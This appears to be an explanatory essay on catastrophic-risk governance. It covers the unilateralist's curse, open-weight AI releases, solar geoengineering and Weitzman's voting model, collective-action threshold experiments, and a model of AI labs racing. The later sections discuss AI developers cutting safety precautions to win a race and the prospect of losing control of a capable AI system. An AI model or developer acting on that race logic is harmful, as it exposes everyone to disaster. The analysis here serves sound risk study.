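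The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the group's bias towards action, though it would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. Deferring to existing law or custom is more practical. In 2003, after two papers that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for dangerous information. National law helps less with global risks, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Where no suitable rule exists, the actors could create one, as American biologists did when they paused recombinant-DNA research in 1974, or hold a vote. If that is impossible, each actor could imagine a vote and act only if a majority would probably approve.

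### Who should have the vote

The simplest electorate is everyone who could start the project. They are often easy to identify and usually know the subject, but they may not be a fair sample. A country that considers a technology too dangerous may never develop it, and would then have no vote on its use. Most of the voters would be countries that favored the technology enough to invest in it.

The vote could also include everyone the project would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who can start a project, two of whom favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. A two-to-one vote would correct for the unilateralist's curse among the three, but would not obviously give them the right to decide for the millions. The paper leaves open who should vote. For catastrophic risks, the wider group seems to have the better claim, since its members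 would bear the harm, but experts may still have to advise it.

A wide vote on whether to publish secret information is difficult, because people cannot judge the secret without learning it. An insider could instead imagine what the public would want if it understood the facts, but one who already wants to publish may too easily imagine that the public agrees.

There is also a case for excluding some capable actors from the vote. If four countries promise to respect the result and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, letting the fifth vote would give it influence over the others without requiring it to give up anything. Excluding it seems fair, but would not prevent it from going ahead.

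### Rabbits, the hydrogen bomb and the Pentagon Papers

Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia is the clearest case of harm that Bostrom and colleagues give. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost to Australian agriculture at about $200 million a year. The release proved impossible to reverse. Western Australia built a 3,256-kilometre fence, but the rabbits had crossed into the state before it was finished, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*.

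But Austin was not the only person to release rabbits. *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions* (Peacock and Abbott, 2013) lists nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits between 1788 and 1900, more than 90 of them from before Austin's release in 1859. Most early releases on the mainland failed, which Peacock and Abbott attribute largely to quolls, which are native predators. They think rabbits later spread from several places, including Austin's estate. But Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 187 rabbits and concluded that Austin's shipment alone caused the invasion, probably because his rabbits were partly wild and so better suited to the country than the earlier tame ones. Of the 62 mainland rabbits they examined, 57 belonged to one closely related group that stretched across the continent.

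A sensible person in 1859 could have looked back on seventy years of rabbit releases and expected little harm from another. Austin's peers would probably have agreed with him. The Acclimatisation Society of Victoria's *The Third Annual Report* (1864) lists him as a life member and records the release of hares, starlings and dozens of sparrows. The colony's legislature helped to pay for the society's work. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, but most of Austin's peers seem to have shared his. They might well have voted to release the rabbits, so the principle of conformity would probably not have prevented the harm.

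The principle gives a clearer answer about the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. In 1979 the staff of the American magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon, but thought secrecy did more harm by letting a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. A vote among those who knew the secret would have gone against them. However, the four governments had an interest in keeping the secret, and the magazine was objecting to their control of it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake.

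Daniel Ellsberg's case is more awkward for the principle. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate, including the American public, might have approved. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the principle's advice can depend entirely on who counts as a voter. It also suggests that officials should not be the only judges of whether to expose their own conduct.

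### Have dissenters usually been right?

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. In *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) suggests that people's instinct to conform may already offset the curse.

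Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done more good than harm in the past, if people were otherwise too obedient. They also suspect that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Moreover, most of these dissenters could not have caused a catastrophe. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily. Good outcomes in such cases are weak evidence for letting one person decide whether to release a virus.

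Another worry in the 2013 paper is that conformity helps groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel is easier to break up if each boss is willing to quit without the others, and society may be better off if such groups find it hard to cooperate.

The model's assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. People read the same papers and share the same teachers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone starts the project worth −1 falls from 58% to about 41% with five actors, and from 97% to about 65% with twenty. The curse is weaker, but still substantial. Shared errors also make voting less useful, as with the rabbits. A reader commenting on the forum essay points out that if most people take their opinions from the same guru, their agreement is little better as evidence than the guru's own view.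 The reader recommends thinking independently but acting together, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues advise.

### Where the curse matters most

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions already control the problem in much of ordinary life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of further testing will follow. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since a market economy benefits from the few that succeed. International negotiations also make states share information and consider each other's views.

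Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention where such safeguards are missing, and tail risk is one of three examples given. When influenza researchers were criticized for making viruses more dangerous, they tended to rely on the usual internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities, a system designed for ordinary research. Estimates of the danger also depend heavily on theory, and people using different theories reach widely different answers. This matters because, under the formula, doubling the typical error while the harm stays the same raises the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead from 58% to 84%.

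The other two examples are weak regulation and new technology. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to control pollution, so nobody stopped companies from adding lead to petrol. A new technology may have no rules at all, and a large company can reach a huge number of people before anyone writes any. Armstrong expected future AI to combine all three problems. The argument persuasively answers the objection about dissenters without dismissing it, because someone who acts alone does much less damage when others can still catch the mistake.

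The release of open-weight AI models now fits this description well, since any one developer can make a capable model permanently available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common test of how much a release adds to the risk from models already available, though small increases can still accumulate.

Developers can disagree in good faith about whether a release does more good than harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a case in which well-funded attackers can steal a withheld model or find a substitute, while poorly funded defenders cannot easily do either. In the main example, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to obtain an equivalent and defenders take 1.43, so withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers. Release may still be worse, because it also helps casual criminals and nobody can undo it. Commey compares four policies, from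 controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. When developers can disagree this much, the one most optimistic about release is likely to decide for everyone.

The model fits less well when developers think it matters who acts first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes AI companies that each distrust their rivals' safety measures and hurry to build a powerful system before a less careful company does. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever starts it, which these companies don't believe. Such a company has little reason to defer to its rivals' doubts, since it expects them to go ahead anyway.

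## Solar geoengineering and the state that wants the most of it

Sharing evidence can weaken the unilateralist's curse, which comes from errors of judgement, but it helps much less when actors want different outcomes. A hot country with failing harvests and a cold country with a lengthening growing season could agree on every climate forecast and still disagree about how warm the planet should be. If cooling the planet is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling can decide the temperature for both.

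Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasted this free driver with the more familiar free rider. A state that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the full cost, while the whole world shares the benefit. Each state is therefore tempted to rely on others' cuts, and the world cuts too little. Solar geoengineering costs so little that one state might pay for it alone, so the world may get too much of it.

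### How the cooling would work, and how it could fail

The best-studied method imitates large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. There the gas turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect some sunlight back into space. These droplets last days or weeks in the lower atmosphere but a year or two in the stratosphere, long enough for winds to spread them widely. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by 0.3 to 0.5°C at the peak.

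Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, or nearly ten million tonnes a year. London's Heathrow airport has about 650 take-offs a day. The programme would cost a few tens of billions of dollars a year. Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody stopped it, but he was using an older estimate of about $8 billion a year. Today's large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles fall out sooner, so an efficient programme would need new aircraft.

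Even with the cooling, the oceans would continue to absorb carbon dioxide and become more acidic. Average rainfall would fall more than if countries had achieved the same cooling by cutting emissions. In climate models, releasing the particles only near the equator or in only one hemisphere greatly changes tropical rainfall, so a state that planned a programme carelessly, or purely for its own benefit, could do serious harm elsewhere. Even a careful planner could not predict all the local effects. Models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*).

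It would also be hard to tell who had been harmed. The Royal Society gives four simulations of temperatures in Beijing that have the same emissions and cooling programme and differ only in natural variation. In the programme's first ten years, the temperature rises in some and levels off or falls in others. A government whose country suffered a drought after the flights began would probably blame the flights, and scientists might need decades to find out whether it was right.

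The cooling would last only as long as the flights continued. If they stopped for good, at least half of the hidden warming would return within ten years, and nearly all of it within twenty. If the programme had been hiding 0.4°C or more, the planet would then warm faster than it has in recent decades, and some ecosystems could collapse. A gap of a few months to a year would probably not cause this. The danger is an event that grounds the aircraft for years, such as a major war, because the warming would then affect countries already in serious trouble. This tail risk grows with the amount of cooling, so the state that wants the most cooling also exposes everyone to the most risk.

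### Weitzman's model

Let *x* be the amount of geoengineering that a nation's citizens prefer, and *y* the amount that the world gets. Each unit too much costs a citizen λ, and each unit too little costs 1 − λ:

loss = λ(*y* − *x*) if *y* is at least *x*

loss = (1 − λ)(*x* − *y*) if *y* is less than *x*

Weitzman assumed that λ is greater than one half, which means that too much geoengineering is worse than too little. He compared this with a criminal trial, in which convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

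Suppose that geoengineering is free and that nobody can undo it. Any nation that wants more will add more, and the others can't take it away. The process stops only when the keenest nation is satisfied:

*y* = the highest *x*

To find the best level for the world as a whole, consider a small increase in *y*. Everyone who already has enough loses λ per unit, and everyone who wants more gains 1 − λ. If *F* is the share of people who already have enough, the average loss per person changes by

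λ*F* − (1 − λ)(1 − *F*) = *F* + λ − 1

This is negative, so the increase is worthwhile, whenever the share of people who want more (1 − *F*) is greater than λ. A vote in which any increase needs a majority of λ applies the same test, and a reduction needs only a share of 1 − λ. Weitzman's theorem is that the level which survives such votes also has the smallest total loss.

Weitzman suggested, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much geoengineering is three times as bad as too little. This makes λ three quarters, so an increase needs 75% of the votes and a reduction needs 25%.

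Suppose five nations of equal size prefer geoengineering levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. If each can act alone, the world gets 5. Under the three-quarters rule, four nations (80%) vote to go from 0 to 1, so the increase passes. Only three (60%) want to go from 1 to 2, so that increase fails. Only one (20%) wants to return to 0, short of the 25% needed, so the level stays at 1.

| Level | How the world might reach it | Total loss |
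| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Complete ban | 2.75 |
| 1 | Three-quarters rule | 2.5 |
| 2 | Simple majority | 3.25 |
| 5 | Each nation acts alone | 10.5 |

A complete ban does almost as well here as the best voting rule, and both do far better than leaving the decision to the free driver. But this ranking depends on λ. Weitzman accepted that too little geoengineering could be the greater danger in some circumstances. If too little were three times as bad as too much, the best level would be 3, with a total loss of 3. The free driver's choice of 5 would then be only slightly worse, with a loss of 3.5, and a ban would be by far the worst choice, with a loss of 8.25. People who disagree about whether to ban the technology may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous warming will be without it.

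### Where the model is weakest

Weitzman assumed that everyone has the same penalties and admitted that he had no strong justification for doing so. The theorem depends on this assumption because a vote counts how many people want more, not how badly they want it. Suppose the nation that prefers 5 faces deadly heat, and each missing unit hurts it ten times as much as before. The vote still gives 1, with a total loss of 11.5. The best level is now 3, with a loss of 9.5. Even letting that nation act alone would be better than the vote, with a loss of 10.5.

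The allocation of votes matters too. If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, Africa's 54 states would have 28% of the votes, enough to block any increase or reverse one. Weitzman suggested weighting votes by population, which would give them less than a fifth.

Another assumption is that nobody can undo the cooling. If other states could cheaply warm the planet again, each side would keep cancelling the other's efforts, and the model would have no definite outcome. Weitzman thought such countermeasures were too difficult to matter, which may be true now but may not stay true.

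He also left out payments and retaliation. In the first example, the free driver loses only 1 if it accepts a level of 1 instead of 5, while the other four nations together gain 9. A modest payment or a credible threat of sanctions costing it more than 1 would persuade it to accept. The free driver therefore looks much less certain to get its way than it does in the model.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the votes would be binding. Weitzman imagined a permanent assembly with an executive to enforce its decisions and a court to settle disputes. He called the proposal naive and had no good answer for why a country would join. The free driver has the least reason to join, since it already gets what it wants. Weitzman did see one advantage over agreements to cut emissions, since countries would not first have to argue about who pays.

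Negotiations at the United Nations Environment Assembly, where environment ministers meet, have been discouraging. Any country there can block a resolution, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*. Switzerland withdrew a proposal in 2019 after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. It tried again in 2024, but countries could not agree even after negotiators reduced the text to a request for a paper on ways to set up a voluntary collection of information. Governments are therefore a long way from accepting binding votes on the temperature.

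### Would a state really act alone?

Joshua Horton, in his 2011 article *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, and others have argued that no state is likely to try solar geoengineering alone. Their reasons are more political than financial. A state could hardly hide thousands of flights a week, and it would have to continue them for decades. Other states could respond with sanctions, countermeasures or force. If two states ran separate programmes, each would disrupt the other's. The few states capable of such a programme also trade with the rest of the world and have much to lose, so they have good reason to seek partners first.

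Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* lends some support to this view, arguing that states could have substantial reason to treat unilateral deployment as a hostile act, since it might change their weather without their consent. But treating deployment as hostile could also lead to war. A threat of retaliation prevents deployment only if the free driver believes it, and a government whose people are dying in heatwaves may decide to risk retaliation.

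The threat also becomes less credible once a programme is running. If opponents forced a large programme to stop, they too would face the warming it had been masking. They would do better to act while it was still small, but they would have the least evidence of harm then.

A state could also form a small coalition instead of acting alone or persuading everyone. Weitzman cites work by Katharine Ricke and colleagues on why a group of states might prefer to keep others out. A small coalition could share the costs and resist sanctions more easily than one state, and it would not have to compromise with countries that wanted less cooling. The excluded countries would be in much the same position as if they faced a single free driver.

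A role-playing exercise at Queen Mary University of London suggests how negotiations could go wrong. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю*, a Ukrainian news report, describes how scientists, military officers and former officials played governments, companies and campaign groups. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might limit their own research. After reports of suspicious flights, they accused each other of running secret programmes and walked out, although some of the suspicions were unfounded. News of climate disasters hardly changed their positions. One exercise cannot show what real governments would do, but it suggests that a state might start a programme because it suspects a rival of running one, even if neither wants much cooling.

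The sceptics are probably right that a small or medium-sized state could not keep up a programme against determined opposition. Their argument is much weaker for a nuclear-armed power or a strong coalition. Either may not need to start the flights, because a believable threat to do so would give it a strong position in any negotiation.

### Companies without a regulator

A company can make solar geoengineering easier for the free driver by developing the technology. Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread them. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that $60 million of this came from a funding round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. Stardust hopes to sell its system to governments.

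On 2 April 2026, Stardust published a 14-page paper on safety and a voluntary code of conduct. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company's leaders have consistently said they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government decided that it was safe and necessary. This limits the company but does little about the free-driver problem, because the one government that approves its use may be the one that wants the most cooling.

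SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* collected reactions from experts. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that works on geoengineering governance, objected that the rules included no independent checks and that Stardust was claiming to be transparent while keeping its particle secret. Janos Pasztor, who wrote a governance report that Stardust endorsed in 2024, wanted to know how the company was putting its principles into practice. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, replied that it would disclose the particle's composition in the coming months and open its work to independent validation.

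By September the company had disclosed two kinds of particle. One is amorphous silica, a common food additive, and the other has a core of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of eggshells, and a silica coating. La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*, an Argentine news report, quotes Yedvab as saying that each million tonnes would cool the planet by 0.9 degrees (apparently Fahrenheit, or about 0.5°C), at a cost of around $10 billion a year. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago who has long studied solar geoengineering, thinks Stardust greatly exaggerates its confidence that the particles are safer than sulphur. The particles might pick up metals or other substances in the air that people would later inhale. Other scientists can test such worries now that the materials are no longer secret.

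A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, didn't wait for government approval. It sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, and had launched 213 balloons by February 2026, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). Mexico banned solar geoengineering over its territory after the company launched balloons there. The amounts released are too small to affect the climate, but the case shows that there is little to stop someone from starting.

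Few international rules apply to solar geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity urged countries to consider prohibiting such projects until more research had been done, but the decision is not binding. The ENMOD treaty forbids hostile changes to the environment, though a state that cooled the planet to save its harvests could deny hostile intent. According to Just Security, a company could also operate from the high seas, outside any state's territory. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned solar geoengineering, but a programme elsewhere could still cool those states.

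### Banning use and banning research

In the *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* of 21 April 2026, the European Union's foreign ministers called for a moratorium on deployment and for full application of the precautionary principle. They also promised to keep discussing international governance, including of research. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* welcomed this but warned against extending the moratorium to research. The EU has spent less than €7 million on research into stratospheric aerosols in more than a decade. It can't detect whether another state is testing them, so it would have to trust others to keep a moratorium.

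African states have gone further and called three times since 2023 for the non-use of solar geoengineering. Their opposition was also one reason the Swiss proposal failed in 2024. Pacific island nations have made similar calls. These countries have called for non-use even though they are among the most exposed to climate change, so a country's preferred level of cooling can't be inferred from its climate alone. It also depends on how much the country trusts whoever would control the programme.

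Researchers disagree about whether non-use should include a ban on experiments. In May 2026 a working paper from the UN Environment Programme concluded that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change, but that continued research under global oversight was prudent. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and colleagues rejected the second conclusion in a journal article that November. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), they oppose developing the technology or testing it outdoors, but would allow ordinary climate research to continue. They argue mainly that only full-scale use could show how the technology affects the climate, so any experiment large enough to prove it safe would already impose the risk.

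By the Royal Society's figures, a three-month experiment in the tropics would have to be three times as large as the Pinatubo eruption to have a clearly detectable effect on the Earth's energy balance. But small experiments can answer other questions, such as how particles grow and how they react with the surrounding air. They might show that a material is unsuitable before a desperate government tries it.

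The experiments in dispute have been tiny. SCoPEx, planned by Harvard researchers, would have released a few kilograms of material from a balloon, less than a typical aircraft flight emits. The researchers called off an equipment test in Sweden in 2021 after opposition from Indigenous Sami leaders, and the project ended in 2024. Also in 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a trial that sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment. Residents had learned what the trial involved only after it began.

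Talati (2025) concludes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that researchers should consult people early and accept independent oversight. She warns that if they can't work openly, companies and armed forces may do the work in secret. She has a stake in this approach because she sits on the committee that oversees a British government programme of 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments. But secret research is a serious danger for supporters of a ban, because the states most likely to obey one are those that want little or no cooling. A free driver could continue its research while those states learned less about its preparations.

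Open research has its own drawback, because a free driver can use published results too. Studies of dangers, such as harm to ozone and rainfall, could persuade it to want less cooling, while engineering work on aircraft and spraying equipment would mostly help it get the cooling it already wants. A rule could treat the two kinds of research differently, though Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues would still object to outdoor tests for either.

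## Why states fail to restrain themselves together

A free driver can cool the planet with only its own aircraft. Most other catastrophic risks call for restraint, and one state's restraint may achieve little if the others carry on. How much it achieves depends on how states' efforts combine.

### Three ways that efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the most careless resident sets the level of protection for everyone. Hirshleifer contrasted this "weakest-link" problem with problems where safety depends on everyone's combined effort or on the single best effort. The economist Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to global dangers.

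Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all states. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so any state can reduce the danger a little by cutting its own emissions. But no state emits enough to remove the danger by stopping alone.

Deflecting an asteroid on course for the Earth takes a single best effort, because if one mission succeeds, a second adds nothing. Unilateral action is enough as long as some state has the means and a strong enough reason to pay. However, a botched attempt could move the point of impact to another country.

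Controlling a pandemic often depends on the weakest participant. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on COVID-19, points out that if one country relaxes its controls and causes an outbreak, every other country suffers. A careful country can't make the world safe by tightening its own controls further, but it can help the weakest country. According to *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a research review, countries may be willing to eliminate a disease only if they are convinced that all the others will too. Even then, the last country would sometimes gain too little from elimination, although the world as a whole would gain, so the others have to pay or pressure it.

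Frontier AI combines two of these problems. Safety research depends on the single best effort, since one state can share its findings with the rest. But if any careless developer could cause a catastrophe, protection depends on the least careful one, and no state can protect everyone by holding back alone.

### When cheating pays and when it doesn't

Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to hold back from a dangerous activity. Each state that holds back loses 3 but provides a benefit of 2 to both states, including itself. In each cell, A's result comes first.

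| | B holds back | B carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A carries on** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 2 by carrying on and 1 by holding back. If B carries on, A gets 0 by carrying on and −1 by holding back. A therefore does better to carry on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both carry on and get 0, when they could each have had 1 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

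Now suppose the activity has a known catastrophic threshold. Unless both states hold back, they will cross it and each will lose a further 10.

| | B holds back | B carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −11, −8 |
| **A carries on** | −8, −11 | −10, −10 |

If B holds back, A now gets 1 by holding back and −8 by carrying on, so it no longer gains by cheating. But if B carries on, A should carry on too, since holding back alone would leave it worse off without preventing anything. Economists call this a coordination game. Both states prefer the outcome in which both hold back, and each will do so if it is confident that the other will. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a large emitter such as China or the United States, which would want to cut its emissions if it expected enough others to do so.

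A small probability of catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game if the loss would be very large and both governments believe the estimate. Suppose cheating gains a state 1 but creates a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which it would lose 10. Its expected loss is 10*q*, so it will hold back only if *q* is above 10%. If it would lose 10,000 instead, a *q* above 0.01% is enough. Barrett (2013) similarly found that a climate treaty can easily coordinate states when they know the threshold and would gain a lot by avoiding it, but that treaties typically fail when the gain is smaller.

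### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would pay to prevent a shared loss. Each student in 30 groups of six received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into their group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

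| Chance of loss | Groups that reached €120 | Average kept if nobody pays | Kept if everyone pays €20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | €20 |

With a 10% risk, a group would have had to pay €120 to avoid an expected loss of €24. Paying would have been a mistake even if everyone had cooperated, so we can't conclude from this result that people neglect unlikely dangers. The 90% result is more worrying, because half of those groups missed the target, most of them narrowly, although reaching it would have left each member with about five times as much as paying nothing.

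The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to an unlikely loss that is well worth preventing. Testing that would require a possible loss many times larger than the cost of avoiding it, but researchers can't take €4,000 from a student who fails to contribute €20.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people are unsure of the amount. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each, and another €20 that they could not spend. Every chip contributed earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players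 proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player contributed far less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no detectable harm. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was still 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

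In games where the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after everyone had contributed, no group avoided the loss. The average contribution fell from 151 chips to 77. Groups also failed every time when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but with an uncertain one most contributed less than they had pledged.

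The players were responding to their incentives, since each did better by leaving the expensive chips to others. With 100 possible positions for the threshold, each additional chip within that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, but an expensive chip cost the buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. The same chip was worth €2 to the group. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each player would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

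By the same arithmetic, a narrower range should restore cooperation, because each extra chip then reduces the risk by more. Buying an extra chip becomes worthwhile once the range is smaller than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction by comparing five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Possible threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
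| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. At 140 to 160, catastrophe occurred every time. The top and bottom rows match the earlier results so closely that they appear to come from the same groups, so only the three middle rows add new evidence. That evidence is still impressive, because cooperation broke down roughly where the theory predicted.

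Many low-probability risks have no known threshold. Nobody can say how many risky virus experiments are too many, or how capable an AI system has to be before its developers lose control of it. Each further step seems to add only a little danger, and the state that takes it gets most of the benefit. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that they would all be better off avoiding. Warnings about how bad the catastrophe would be may do little to change this. Evidence about where the danger begins could help more, but it might have to be very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reports a later experiment, suggests that uncertainty may have to fall to between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value. Even then, groups did not reliably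 contribute enough to be certain of avoiding catastrophe.

These success rates don't carry over to governments. The players were students with a few tens of euros at stake. They were anonymous, had equal funds, and couldn't punish or pay one another. Governments can do both, and they can negotiate for decades, so they might do better. But the students also saw the wheel and agreed on the odds, while governments argue about the odds and answer to voters and industries that may gain from continuing the risky activity. The incentives are more likely to carry over, since they would apply to a state that cares mainly about its own costs and benefits.

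States can also change those incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by free riding, it will want to join as long as enough others do. The treaty then creates a coordination game even though nobody knows the natural threshold.

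### Racing with less care

In both experiments, carrying on saved money but gave nobody an advantage over anyone else. In a technology race, a competitor may cut precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

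If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose that one team reduces its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it an expected *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

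or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. Care declines as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from having made its own AI dangerous.

Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team needs to cut precautions only enough to stay ahead of the next one. With a large lead, it can stay safe. But with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The formulas give the following risks when *μ* is 2, meaning that a team can make up for half the full range of skill by dropping all precautions.

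| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own skill. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

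These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that cutting precautions always speeds a team up and that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Its result about information is also a problem for anyone who wants an agreement. Armstrong and his colleagues admit that secrecy can make trust harder. States that promise to hold back need to know whether their rivals are keeping the promise. This is different from knowing how far ahead those rivals are, but an inspector could hardly learn one without learning something about the other.

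### The United States and China

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on how the possible gain from winning compares with the danger.

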